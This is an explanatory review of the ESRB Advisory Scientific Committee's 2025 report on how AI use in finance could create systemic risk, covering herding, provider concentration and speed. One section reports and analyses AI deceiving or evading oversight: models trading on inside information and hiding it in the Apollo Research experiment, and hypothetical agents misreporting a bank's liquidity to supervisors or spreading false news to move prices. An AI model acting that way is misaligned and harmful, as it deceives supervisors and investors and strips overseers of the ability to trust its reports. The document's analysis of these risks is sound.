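# The European Systemic Risk Board's Advisory Scientific Committee report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk

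## What is the report, and what authority does it have?

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), by Stephen Cecchetti, Robin Lumsdaine, Tuomas Peltonen and Antonio Sánchez Serrano, examines how the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in finance could make financial crises more likely or more severe, and what European regulators could do about it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body, released it on 4 December 2025 with a press notice, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025). It is number 16 in a series of reports from the board's Advisory Scientific Committee. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the system can no longer serve the economy. The report matches eleven features of present AI, and two that AI might acquire later, to five familiar sources of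 that risk.

The report's data stop at 26 August 2025 and writing continued that autumn, so most of its figures on AI are now out of date. Its analysis of finance is much less dated.

### The board, the committee and the authors

The EU created the ESRB through *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). The board works on macroprudential policy, meaning the rules and tools that protect the financial system as a whole rather than individual firms. It brings together the European Central Bank (ECB), national central banks, European and national supervisors, the European Commission and some independent experts, according to the notes to a later ESRB press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Its General Board, chaired by ECB president Christine Lagarde, adopts its formal positions.

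The Advisory Scientific Committee does research to inform those decisions. It has fifteen experts, most of them professors of finance or economics, plus the chair of a parallel technical committee, according to the ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee* page. The General Board appoints the fifteen experts. The ESRB (2026) said in a May call for new members that employees of the central banks and supervisory authorities represented on the board cannot apply, which makes the committee somewhat independent of the people it advises.

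Two of the four authors, Cecchetti of Brandeis University and Lumsdaine of American University, sit on the committee. Cecchetti (2024), in *Commitment of Independence*, signed the declaration by the chair and two vice-chairs that they hold no function in the financial industry. Thorsten Beck is the chair, so Cecchetti is a vice-chair. The other two authors, Peltonen and Sánchez Serrano, work for the ESRB. So outsiders and ESRB staff wrote the report together, and the acknowledgements thank the ESRB's Secretariat, technical committee and General Board for comments.

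The report is not official ESRB policy. Its last page states that the views are the authors' own, need not match those of the ESRB or its members, and should not be read as warnings or recommendations under Article 16 of the founding regulation, which the ESRB has to adopt formally. The General Board had to authorise publication, as ESRB rules require for the committee's reports, but that did not mean it endorsed the contents. Cyprus Mail's *EU banks resilient but risks remain from instability warns ESRB* (2025) reported the approval on 3 October 2025.

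An example of formal action is the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), which the General Board adopted under Article 16 on 25 June 2026. It concerns AI models that can find software flaws and carry out attacks on their own. That month the board also raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe". In the warning, published in the EU's Official Journal, the board calls on supervisors to make sure that payment and settlement systems have adequate protection. The warning credits a June 2026 ESRB note and draws on a 2020 ESRB report on cyber risk, but it does not cite the committee's report.

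Any influence the report has therefore comes from its arguments, and there is some sign of that influence. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026), an account of a speech by Lagarde, repeats the committee's point that firms relying on similar AI models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce price moves.

The authors disclose in the first footnote that Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool that summarises documents, produced the first draft of the executive summary from an earlier version of the text. They then edited it extensively, and they limited AI tools elsewhere to minor editing. Where the summary and the body differ, it is safer to rely on the body. The summary lists AI's features "in order of importance", but in the body the authors arrange them largely by how many sources of risk each one touches, and decline to say anything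 about intensity. Readers can't tell whether the software or an editor introduced that phrase.

### Five sources of systemic risk

Cecchetti and colleagues see the same bad incentive behind every source on their list. Deposit insurance, emergency lending by central banks and limited liability let the owners and managers of financial firms keep the gains from risk while passing on part of the losses, so they take more risk than is good for society.

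A *liquidity mismatch* arises when an institution holds assets that it cannot sell quickly without loss and funds them with money that can be withdrawn at once. For example, a bank may use current-account deposits to fund twenty-year mortgages. The report pairs this with *information sensitivity*. Most depositors never think about their bank's loan book because deposit insurance means they don't have to. Once they start to worry about what their deposits are worth, the deposits have become information-sensitive, and a sudden shift of that kind can set off a run that the bank cannot meet.

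*Common exposure* means that many institutions could lose money from the same cause, such as a wave of mortgage defaults. The report compares it to a biological system without diversity, which a single change in climate can destroy. The exposure can be indirect. A fund that has to sell its bonds quickly drives down the price for everyone else who holds them, including firms that have never dealt with the fund.

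*Interconnectedness* is the network of claims and services through which one firm's trouble spreads to others. In a chain, one bank's default weakens its lender, whose losses weaken the next lender. In a hub-and-spoke system, a single large firm is at the center, and its distress reaches all the others at once. The report acknowledges that a hub is also a common exposure, so the categories overlap.

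*Lack of substitutability* is dependence on a service with so few suppliers that, if one fails, nobody can replace it in time. The report's example is a faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, which brought down millions of Windows computers that people then had to repair by hand. The report dates the incident to July 2025, an error that doesn't affect its point. It happened in July 2024, and Lagarde (2024), in *Technology as a new frontier for macroprudential policy*, described it that September and put the number of affected devices at over eight million.

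The last is *leverage*, the use of borrowed money, together with *procyclicality*, the tendency of finance to amplify both booms and busts. Suppose a fund has €10 of its own money and €90 of debt, and holds €100 of shares, so its leverage (assets divided by capital) is 10. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund has €95 of assets and still owes €90. It has lost half its capital, and its leverage has risen to 19. To get back to 10, it must sell €45 of shares, nearly half of what it has left, into a falling market where other leveraged funds are likely to be selling for the same reason. In a boom the reverse happens, as rising prices lift the value of collateral and make it easier to borrow and buy more.

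The report asks whether AI amplifies existing sources of systemic risk or creates new ones, but its use of this list partly settles the question in advance. It treats the list of sources as complete and only the list of AI's features as speculative, so a wholly new kind of danger would have no column to go in. Assuming that the list is complete is reasonable, given how often old mechanisms have turned up in new crises, but the report doesn't test that assumption.

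EU law also uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the most capable general-purpose AI models count as having systemic risk because of their capabilities or reach. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The harms the Act covers include major accidents, threats to public health and damage to democratic processes. This classification doesn't depend on whether banks use the model, so a simple credit-scoring program that every bank in Europe relied on could be a systemic risk in the financial sense but fall far below the Act's threshold. The June 2026 warning uses the phrase in both senses.

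### What the authors mean by AI

Cecchetti and colleagues take their working definition of AI from the International AI Safety Report 2025, which they cite under the name of its lead author, Yoshua Bengio. They define AI as general-purpose technology, able to perform a wide range of tasks, that is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose systems at the time. Because the definition sets only a minimum capability, it also covers the stronger models released since. Their remark that such systems surpass people in only a limited set of tasks fits these newer models less well. By June 2026, the ESRB described frontier models as rivalling leading human experts at finding ways to carry out cyberattacks.

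Elsewhere the report defines AI much more broadly. Its box on the concept of AI includes ordinary algorithms, machine learning (programs that infer patterns from data), generative AI and AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through several steps with limited human direction). The choice of definition affects which evidence counts as evidence about AI. For example, high-speed trading programs have caused flash crashes, but they were AI only under the broader definition.

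The report makes a technical error when it describes a large language model as a program that "scans its training data" for every query and returns the statistically most likely reply. During training, software adjusts billions of parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, until the model predicts text well. The finished model does not search the training text, though it can reproduce passages that it has in effect memorised. To answer a query, it calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. Some products first search the web or a firm's files, as a separate step, and pass the results to the model.

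The report gets this right later, when it compares a model's output to the fitted values of a regression and describes billions of parameters estimated from data. The mistake would matter to a supervisor who took it literally and thought answers came from a search. That supervisor might ask for the passage behind a bad answer, but there may be no such passage when a model computes its answers from parameters. This is part of why AI systems are hard to monitor.

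### Uses of AI, and how common they are

The report studies how investors and financial firms use AI. It does not examine the algorithms themselves, because it considers AI, like any other technology, to be outside the scope of financial regulation and holds that only its uses create the spillovers that justify intervention. It concentrates on the supply of financial services, which it considers the more direct and less speculative channel. It covers effects on jobs, and through jobs on borrowers, more briefly and relies on others' work for them. It does not discuss the risk that a bank falls behind by not adopting AI or chooses the wrong system.

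Given that choice of subject, it matters how much AI the financial sector was using, but the report has thin evidence on this. Its main table comes from a spring 2023 survey in which the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, asked 85 EU banks about fourteen kinds of application, from fraud detection to credit scoring. For most applications, most banks neither used AI nor planned to in the short term. Those that did use it relied mainly on decision trees, random forests and regression, which are statistical methods much older than chatbots. Very few reported any language processing. The table therefore mostly records technology that falls outside the report's working definition of AI. The report acknowledges that the survey was already out of date, and says that the 2024 figures looked similar but came in a less accessible format.

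Insurers were further along in adopting AI. Half of those that answered a survey by the EU's insurance regulator were using it in non-life business by 2024, and 24% were using it in life insurance. Asset managers used AI mainly to support decisions that people still made.

In 2026, nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks (broadly, the large ones that the ECB supervises directly) use generative AI, according to a speech by Lagarde that the ECB lists as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). The difference between this figure and the 2023 one is not a growth rate, because the samples of banks differ and the 2023 survey asked about each application separately, while a bank could presumably count among the nine in ten if its staff only used a chatbot to draft documents. Most current uses involve limited autonomy, according to Lagarde in The Brussels Times, and only 5% of asset managers in a survey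 this year gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The 5% figure is more relevant than the adoption figure to the dangers of machines trading by themselves.

### The footnote on AI companies' valuations

The report focuses on how AI is used and says little about the high share prices of AI companies, which central bankers now talk about most. It covers them in one sentence of a footnote, which says that a sharp correction would be an additional financial risk. Another footnote says that overinvestment in AI may leave behind little of lasting use, unlike overinvestment in railways or fibre-optic cable.

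A year later the worry had grown and had moved from shares to debt. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, named AI and government bond markets as the two risks that had increased most since the year before. AI infrastructure companies had issued record amounts of debt. A growing share of the financing was off their balance sheets or circular, with chip makers and cloud companies investing in AI laboratories that promised in return to buy their hardware and services. The ECB expects the large American technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. According to Colliander, its analysis now includes the possibility that AI companies will compete with governments for borrowing, which could raise financing costs or crowd out other investment. Investment funds have also bought more AI shares and bonds, so a quick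 fall in the value of these assets could lead to large withdrawals and forced sales.

The report's scope excludes a crash in AI shares, although its five sources of systemic risk fit the subject well. The borrowing behind the AI boom is leverage, and the funds, insurers and private lenders that have all invested in it share a common exposure. The exclusion is defensible because a crash would hurt even a pension fund that had never used a language model, so it is a separate subject from the use of AI in finance.

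Banks would probably not be hit first. Vujčić described them as well capitalised and profitable, but was more guarded about investment funds and private lenders, where the authorities' tools are still limited. Even so, the ECB's banking supervisors warned in the *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), which they prepared for euro area finance ministers on 9 November, that the growing debts of AI-related firms could eventually spill over to banks.

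## How could AI make a financial crisis more likely or more severe?

Cecchetti and colleagues answer this question with a grid that compares eleven features of present AI with the five sources of systemic risk. They shade a box wherever they think a feature creates or amplifies a source. The shading reflects their own judgement, and they give a short argument for each feature. The grid shows how AI might contribute to a crisis, but they don't estimate how likely or how large any of these effects would be.

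The report lists eleven features of AI that can add to systemic risk: monitoring challenges, concentration of providers, model uniformity, excessive trust, speed, opacity, malicious use, hallucinations (plausible but false output), dependence on past data, unsettled legal status and inscrutability. In the report, monitoring challenges contribute to all five sources of systemic risk, concentration and uniformity to four each, and legal status and inscrutability to only one each. Nine of the eleven features contribute to liquidity mismatch, and nine to common exposure.

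### How much the ranking means

The executive summary's "order of importance" largely reflects how many shaded boxes each feature has, and Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature with two boxes could be more dangerous than one with four. They also use a different order in a policy note of January 2026, where concentration comes first and monitoring third among the five features they consider most worth stressing.

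The count also depends on how the report divides the features. Monitoring challenges, opacity and inscrutability all result largely from the complexity of AI systems, yet monitoring is at the top of the list with five boxes and inscrutability is at the bottom with one. Treating them as a single feature would produce a different ranking from the same facts. At least one box also lacks an explanation, because the paragraph on uniformity connects it to common exposure, leverage and liquidity mismatch but doesn't identify the fourth source. Malicious use comes seventh in the summary, although cyberattacks are the AI risk on which the ESRB has since issued a formal warning.

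The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what supervisors should worry about first. The arguments behind it are more useful, but some are much stronger than others.

### Monitoring challenges

Developers may be unable to predict what their own models will do. A bank may not know whether an AI agent is acting as intended, and a supervisor may not know whether the bank is complying with the rules. This may cause no losses while markets are calm, but it allows exposures to grow unnoticed. For example, two software vendors could adapt the same underlying model and sell the results under different names, so their customers wouldn't know that they relied on the same model.

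When bad news arrives, lenders and depositors discover several hidden connections at once. The institutions with the most debt or the most easily withdrawn funding have the least time to adjust, and some may find out only then that nobody else offers a service they depend on.

This argument is plausible, but poor monitoring can't start a crisis by itself. Some other weakness has to exist and go unnoticed, which is another reason to doubt that poor monitoring belongs at the top of the list.

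### Concentration of providers

Thousands of companies use AI models from a very small number of providers, because building such models is extremely expensive. If a provider suffers a software fault or a ransomware attack, all its customers are affected at once, and they cannot switch quickly because switching is also expensive. Cecchetti and colleagues add that a provider's attitude to risk may differ from what financial stability requires, and that its products may carry that attitude into every bank that uses them.

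The report's evidence of concentration among AI suppliers is weak for banks, where it matters most. It cites an estimate that ChatGPT had over 60% of subscriptions to generative AI, which is a poor guide to what banks use. The argument that concentration is a risk has since become stronger. In June 2026 a US export-control directive abruptly cut off European access to two advanced models, as The Brussels Times reported on 2 October. A bank can protect itself against a software fault at one supplier by keeping a second, but that may not help if both are American and Washington restricts both.

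In November the ECB published a special study, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). It draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The study's main finding is that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud and a fund that uses it for research could both lose the service if they depend on the same model or cloud company. Financial firms are also exposed indirectly, through the companies they lend to or invest in. Many companies stand to gain or lose from AI, according to an indicator built for the study, and most of them are in information technology and finance.

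The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, also wrote that month, in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), that heavy reliance on a few outside providers adds to operational risk. This evidence shows that the dependence exists and extends beyond the financial sector, but it does not measure how much a failure would cost.

### Model uniformity

If many institutions rely on the same AI model or the same data, one flaw can make them all wrong. Even a model without flaws can lead them to react to news in the same way. They then sell the same assets at the same time, and leverage forces further sales as prices fall. If they come to believe that the model is faulty, they may all abandon the positions it recommended, which can lead to a run.

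Cecchetti and colleagues think AI may worsen an existing problem of uniformity in risk management. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers already have more than half of the market for financial risk management systems.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not part of their report, shows why similarity matters so much. Suppose there are 100 funds, and on a given day each has a 5% chance of selling a certain bond. On average five funds sell. If *n* is the number of funds, *p* the chance that each one sells and *r* the correlation between any two funds' decisions, the variance of the number of sellers is

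*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from five, is the square root of this.

| Correlation between funds | Average number selling | Standard deviation | Chance that half or more sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent decisions) | 5 | 2.2 | practically zero |
| 0.3 | 5 | 12.1 | about 2% |
| 1 (all follow one model) | 5 | 21.8 | 5% |

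(The 2% assumes a beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model correlated yes-or-no decisions. The correlation alone does not determine it.)

The average and each fund's own risk of selling are the same in every row, so a supervisor who examined the funds one at a time would see no difference between the first row and the last. But in the last row, all 100 funds sell on one day in twenty, and on those days there may be nobody to buy.

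### Do language models herd?

The calculation shows what effect correlation would have, but not whether AI increases it. Researchers have begun to test this, and the answer depends on how they define herding. Herding can mean that traders ignore what they know and copy the crowd, or that they reach the same decision without observing each other because they think alike.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists from the US Federal Reserve system, tested whether language models imitate other traders. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but used language models instead of people. The traders are offered an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and receives a private signal, white or blue, that points to the right value 70% of the time. Traders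 must say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing for each colour. Hansen and Lee call it rational to buy on the colour that points to 100 and sell on the colour that points to 0.

The models did this in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. They also traded without regard to their signal less often, in at most 9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for people. When they did, they traded against the crowd.

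This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the models didn't learn from other people's trades. In the second version of the game, prices adjust slowly and copying the crowd can be profitable, but the models missed this. In one case, after four purchases and one sale, a model valued the asset at 70 if it received a white signal and 30 if it received a blue one. The correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price of 62, so it should have bought either way.

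In an updated version presented at a joint Bank of Finland and ESRB conference in June, Hansen and Lee (2026) told the models when herding is profitable. The models then ignored their signals in 59% of decisions, against 12% for the professionals, and most of this was herding. The models' average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A trading firm would want that profit and would presumably give its models the same advice. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that herding adds to losses in the worst cases whether or not it is profitable.

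Other reasons for caution are that the four models tested were already old by late 2026 and that they differed greatly. In the first version of the game, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37%. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a set of comments on the study for a central bank conference, Liu asks what would count as private information for an AI in a real market, since nearly everything available to it is public.

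The strongest objection to the reassuring reading is that if every model uses the same public news, traders who ignore the crowd and follow their own information may still all make the same trades.

The evidence on AI models making similar decisions is more worrying. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes a market game in which human players have usually produced bubbles and crashes. Language models kept prices close to the asset's true value, but their final results varied less than people's.

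*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly seven AI models responded to 64 trading scenarios, after removing the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more correlated between capable models than between weak ones, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds generally, buying from several providers protects a bank against an outage but does little to make its decisions different from its competitors'. However, the sample is small, and the 21 pairs of models are not independent because they all come from the same seven models.

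Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. As they replaced more of the random traders with models, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The models improved this market even though it was far from perfect, which is evidence against Cecchetti and colleagues' claim that AI could make markets more efficient only if markets were perfect.

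The improvement disappeared when every model received the same false commentary, which claimed that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high. When only models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures whether they follow instructions. Even so, it shows that agreement among models, which helps when their shared information is right, is harmful when that information is wrong.

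The risk also depends on the type of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Some used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action pays best. These investors all withdrew, even when the fund was sound, because each default during training lowered the value they placed on staying. Investors run by language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but when its condition was middling they made different predictions about what the others would do, and their withdrawals were hard to anticipate. Trading firms commonly use reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, so the language models' better results with sound funds offer limited reassurance.

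These experiments support the claim that AI traders can fail together when they share bad information, bad training or a profitable reason to follow the crowd, but not the broader claim that AI herds more than people do.

### Excessive trust

Cecchetti and colleagues describe how trust in an AI model can build and then collapse. The model outperforms people in good times, so its users trust it more, take more risk and give it tasks it hasn't been tested on. They also check its work less and stop consulting other sources. When someone finds a serious error, users lose trust in the model, though they may have nothing to replace it with, and rush to exit positions they took on its advice.

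The report cites psychological research by Klingbeil and co-authors (2024), which found that people who knew that advice came from an AI relied on it too much, and followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. It also cites studies which found that people are slow to trust an algorithm, but abandon it faster than they would a human adviser once they see it make a mistake.

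These findings fit together well, but they concern individuals. A bank's committees and model-testing teams might slow both the trust and the panic. The research also does not cover whether people who abandon an algorithm then sell what it recommended. The sequence seems most likely among small investors who take advice directly from a chatbot.

### Speed

On 6 May 2010 a flash crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from the value of American shares, according to Ross and colleagues. Cecchetti and colleagues note that such crashes have so far done limited harm, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. They worry that AI will bring the same speed to slower parts of finance, including clearing and settlement, which complete a trade after the parties agree on it.

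Speed is dangerous mainly in combination with other features. The leveraged fund described earlier had to sell €45 of shares after a 5% fall. If such funds sell over a week, pension funds and other slow investors have time to notice that prices are low and buy. But if they all sell within a minute, the price can fall far enough to force another round of sales before those investors can act. Speed also leaves people less time to stop a faulty process, and stopping it may itself do harm if there is no substitute.

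### Opacity and inscrutability

Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate the danger of opacity with AIG, the American insurer that nearly failed in 2008. AIG had obligations to firms throughout the financial system, but even its counterparties could not see most of them. When AIG got into difficulty, these counterparties hurried to close their positions. Cecchetti and colleagues fear that AI will make it easier to conceal such exposures, or that staff will use AI without permission or without knowing that their software contains it.

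The comparison with AIG fits concealment better than opacity in general, because AIG's counterparties lacked a list of its contracts. A bank could publish every position it holds and still be unable to explain why its AI chose them. The report connects this second problem, inscrutability, only to liquidity mismatch. If a model behaves unexpectedly and nobody can explain why, investors may decide to pull out without waiting for an explanation.

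### Hallucinations, past data and legal status

A false statement by an AI can lead investors to take bad positions, and fire sales can follow when they discover the error. This can threaten the whole system only if many users receive the same falsehood. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some errors will cancel out across users, but many won't. Ross and colleagues cite research on more than 350 models, which found that the models agreed on roughly 60% of incorrect answers.

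Relying on past data is an old problem in risk management. The data contain few rare disasters, so models may underestimate the danger and lead firms to take too much risk. Cecchetti and colleagues add that if all the models underestimate it by a similar amount, a run can begin when investors learn that the estimates are wrong, before any disaster happens. They also acknowledge that AI could help firms imagine and test more extreme scenarios.

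Under legal status, the report considers court rulings, such as a finding that a provider trained its model unlawfully on copyrighted or private data. If the ruling made the model unusable and there were few alternatives, many financial firms could lose the same service at once. The report links this channel only to lack of substitutability. The loss of access in June 2026 happened this way, although the order came from a government rather than a court.

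## What if AI systems deceive, collude or escape control?

Cecchetti and colleagues examine eleven features of AI that people still direct, even when it works badly or a criminal uses it. They add two "potential" features for a future in which people no longer do. In one, AI becomes self-aware and humans lose control of it. In the other, people rely on AI so completely that they can no longer do the work themselves. The report links both to every source of systemic risk except leverage.

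### How each could lead to a crisis

Cecchetti and colleagues define loss of control as AI acting autonomously, ignoring commands or only pretending to follow them, or changing the objectives that people gave it. Their brief account of how this could lead to a crisis implies roughly the following steps. AI systems at many institutions build up similar positions, and links to one another, that people cannot see. Staff and supervisors still believe they are in charge, which psychologists call the illusion of control, so nobody limits the exposures or develops a substitute. When losses come, they hit many institutions at once, and an AI system may itself do something that makes depositors and investors start to worry.

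The financial system can come to rely completely on AI even if no AI system misbehaves. People who leave a task to AI gradually lose the skill to do it, so nobody can take over if the service stops. The system then also takes on whatever attitude to risk a few providers have built into their models, including how far firms depend on funding that can be withdrawn at once.

European banks already have to list all their uses of AI and draw up procedures for switching them off safely, according to Business AM's *Europese en Amerikaanse financiële toezichthouders maken zich zorgen over AI-risico's bij banken* (2026), which draws on Reuters. These procedures help only if someone can do the work once the AI is off. A lender that switches off its credit model, for example, might find that it no longer employs enough people who can assess loans.

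The report doesn't explain why it leaves out leverage. An AI system seeking higher returns could borrow to get them, as people do. According to the report, providers' preferences would determine how much risk firms take under complete reliance, and borrowing is one of the main ways to take more risk.

### Losing control without self-awareness

The report treats self-awareness as the cause of lost control, which makes a practical danger depend on an unsolved question about machine minds. But lost control as the report describes it doesn't require self-awareness. An earlier passage gives a simpler cause. AI maximises an objective subject to constraints, so if people specify either one wrongly, they may get a result they didn't want.

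For example, suppose a bank instructs an AI agent to keep its reported liquidity above the legal minimum at the lowest cost. The bank wants to hold enough liquid assets, but its instruction is about the reported figure, and misreporting may be the cheapest way to keep that figure high. Even an agent without self-awareness could do this if it has access to the accounts and nobody reliably checks its work.

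Cecchetti and colleagues give a similar example in a footnote, in which a model sends supervisors reports that misrepresent a bank's balance sheet so that the bank appears to comply with the rules. The bank looks healthy to the supervisor until the shortage can no longer be hidden, and then depositors learn about the shortage and the false reports at the same time. In another example, a model that can predict how certain traders react to news spreads false information to move prices in its favour. Someone may correct the story within the hour, but leveraged funds may already have had to sell.

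The footnote is in the passage on concentration of providers, which is one of the present features, so the report treats similar behaviour as a present risk in one place and a future risk in another. In the footnote's last example, an AI designs complex financial products only to earn revenue for its owner. This isn't a loss of control, because the owner gets what it wants while other people are harmed, so better control by the owner wouldn't prevent it.

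### The insider-trading experiment

The report's best evidence of deception is in its discussion of market-abuse law. Cecchetti and colleagues write that language models have in some cases traded on inside information and hidden this from people. They cite an experiment reported in *Large Language Models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure*, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presented the experiment at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so the models tested are now several generations old.

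The word "cases" could suggest that this happened at a real firm. The report also omits a condition stated in the title, that the models were under pressure. The experiment shows that such behaviour was possible, but it can't show how often a trading firm would encounter it, particularly with the models of late 2026.

Even so, the experiment undermines the report's division between present and future features. The report includes pretending to obey in its description of a future AI, but researchers had observed something very close to it two years before the report came out. They had not observed a full loss of control, because they could end the experiment at any time. Deception would become loss of control only if the system also had enough access to do damage and people could not stop it.

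One model that trades on a tip is a problem for one firm and its regulator. It could become a systemic problem if many firms used similar models that were more likely to cheat under pressure, because a falling market puts every fund under pressure at once. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would happen. If it would, a model's good behaviour in calm markets would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a crisis. Asking the model to explain its trades wouldn't help much either, because the experiment also found concealment.

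### Trading programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can also harm a market while doing exactly what their owners want. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, modelled a market in which several speculators have private information about an asset's value, then replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs. The programs consistently earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent.

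They can do this by trading less. A speculator who buys heavily on good news pushes the price towards the asset's true value, which uses up the profit. If all the speculators trade less, the price stays wrong for longer and each of them earns more. Ordinarily this wouldn't last, because each speculator could gain by trading heavily while the others didn't. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that keep the programs from trading heavily.

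One is a price trigger, in which the programs trade cautiously as long as the price stays within a normal range. A large move suggests that somebody has traded heavily, and the programs respond by doing the same, which removes the reward for abandoning caution first. This works when there is little random trading, so that price moves reveal what rivals are doing, and when many of the other investors pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

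The other mechanism, over-pruning, is a flaw in how the programs learn. An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Suppose that, while its rivals hold back, a program earns 4 every time it trades cautiously. If it trades aggressively, it gains 25 half the time and loses 15 the other half, for an average of 5. Aggressive trading is therefore better. The program starts with correct estimates, and after each trade it updates the estimate for the strategy it used:

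new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest result.

If the first aggressive trade loses 15, the estimate falls from 5 to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3. This is below 4, so the program switches to cautious trading. It then has no new aggressive trades to learn from, so it never corrects the estimate. Early gains only delay the switch, because the program keeps trading aggressively until a bad run pushes the estimate below 4. Programs of this kind usually try other strategies at random during training, but less often as training goes on. If all of them give up on aggressive trading this way, they earn the same high profits as a cartel.

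In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein and Dou attribute the price trigger to "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning to "artificial stupidity". Making the programs either more or less sophisticated would therefore not reliably solve the problem.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. This is a fair objection to the word, and it matters in law, because an investigator wouldn't find an agreement between these programs. But it doesn't change the economic result that prices contain less information and the speculators' extra profit comes from whoever trades with them.

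The study is a simulation, so it doesn't show that real trading firms' programs collude. Its results concern profits and the accuracy of prices, so they suggest a continuing cost to other investors rather than a cause of crises. The price trigger might be more dangerous, though this is speculation, because many programs could change their behaviour at once without any news.

Cecchetti and colleagues mention collusion only indirectly, in a footnote to their passage on loss of control. The footnote cites a 2020 study of colluding pricing algorithms as an example of AI acting against society's interests. But a program that colludes because its owner told it to maximise profit is following its instructions, and such collusion doesn't require a future kind of AI.

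### Can today's AI pursue goals?

In a box on trust, Cecchetti and colleagues state that today's AI can neither pursue abstract goals nor adopt human values. They cite *Comparing minds and machines*, a 2021 Bank of England working paper by Buckmann, Haldane and Hüser. It predates ChatGPT, so it can't be evidence about the systems of 2025.

The claim about goals was doubtful when the report came out and is wrong now. An AI agent can take a broad instruction, work out the steps, and change its plan when a step fails. The cyberattacks that the ESRB warned about in June 2026 require this, since an instruction like "get into this bank's network" gives the agent a goal but leaves it to work out the steps. The claim also conflicts with the report's footnote about a model that spreads false news for its own benefit, because such a model would be pursuing a goal.

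Whether AI can adopt human values is a harder question. If AI can pursue goals but can't adopt human values, the risk is greater than the report suggests. A system that can't pursue goals can do only limited damage on its own, but one that pursues them well without sharing its users' values could do much more.

### How much authority has finance given to AI?

So far, financial firms have mostly kept people in charge of decisions. Lagarde puts the share of asset managers that give AI any autonomy at 5%, while 64% of the 125 European asset managers in the *EFAMA survey* (Knab, 2026) have AI in live use. In another survey, nearly half of the firms have generative AI in production, but autonomy remains limited (Lyudvig, 2026, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*).

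The 5% is reassuring about the near future, but it counts managers and not the money they manage, so one very large fund could matter more than dozens of small ones. It is also weak evidence about specialised trading firms, where automation is most advanced. And in practice, it can be hard to tell whether AI is advising or deciding. A manager who approves two hundred AI recommendations a day and almost never rejects one has kept the authority to decide but exercises little of it. The excessive trust described earlier could lead to this without anyone choosing to give AI more power.

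Firms may also be holding back because autonomy hasn't been profitable. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research by the EU's securities regulator, which found that the few funds that advertise their use of AI performed no better or worse than similar funds and didn't charge higher fees. Investors at times withdrew money from some of them. In Knab's survey, 91% of managers plan to spend more on AI but only 21.5% measure the return on it, so many firms don't know whether their AI makes money.

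If AI-run funds clearly outperformed other funds, competition could quickly erode this caution. Some customers already seem ready for such funds. Half of Belgian investors under 35 would consider a fund managed entirely by AI, according to a poll by the bank ING in Analist.be's *ING-beleggersbarometer*. Of all investors polled, 53% already use AI for investment advice or are considering it, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Investors who would consider an AI-run fund may not buy one, but their interest suggests that demand won't be the main obstacle.

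### Malicious use

A person who deliberately misuses AI can cause a crisis even if the AI stays under human control. Cecchetti and colleagues consider dangers from inside a firm, such as fraud by staff, and from outside. Criminals can use AI to defraud many more people at once. Hostile states can use it to build cyberweapons that are more powerful, harder to detect and quicker to deploy. Possible targets include major banks, payment systems and central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and seller in a trade and guarantee it.

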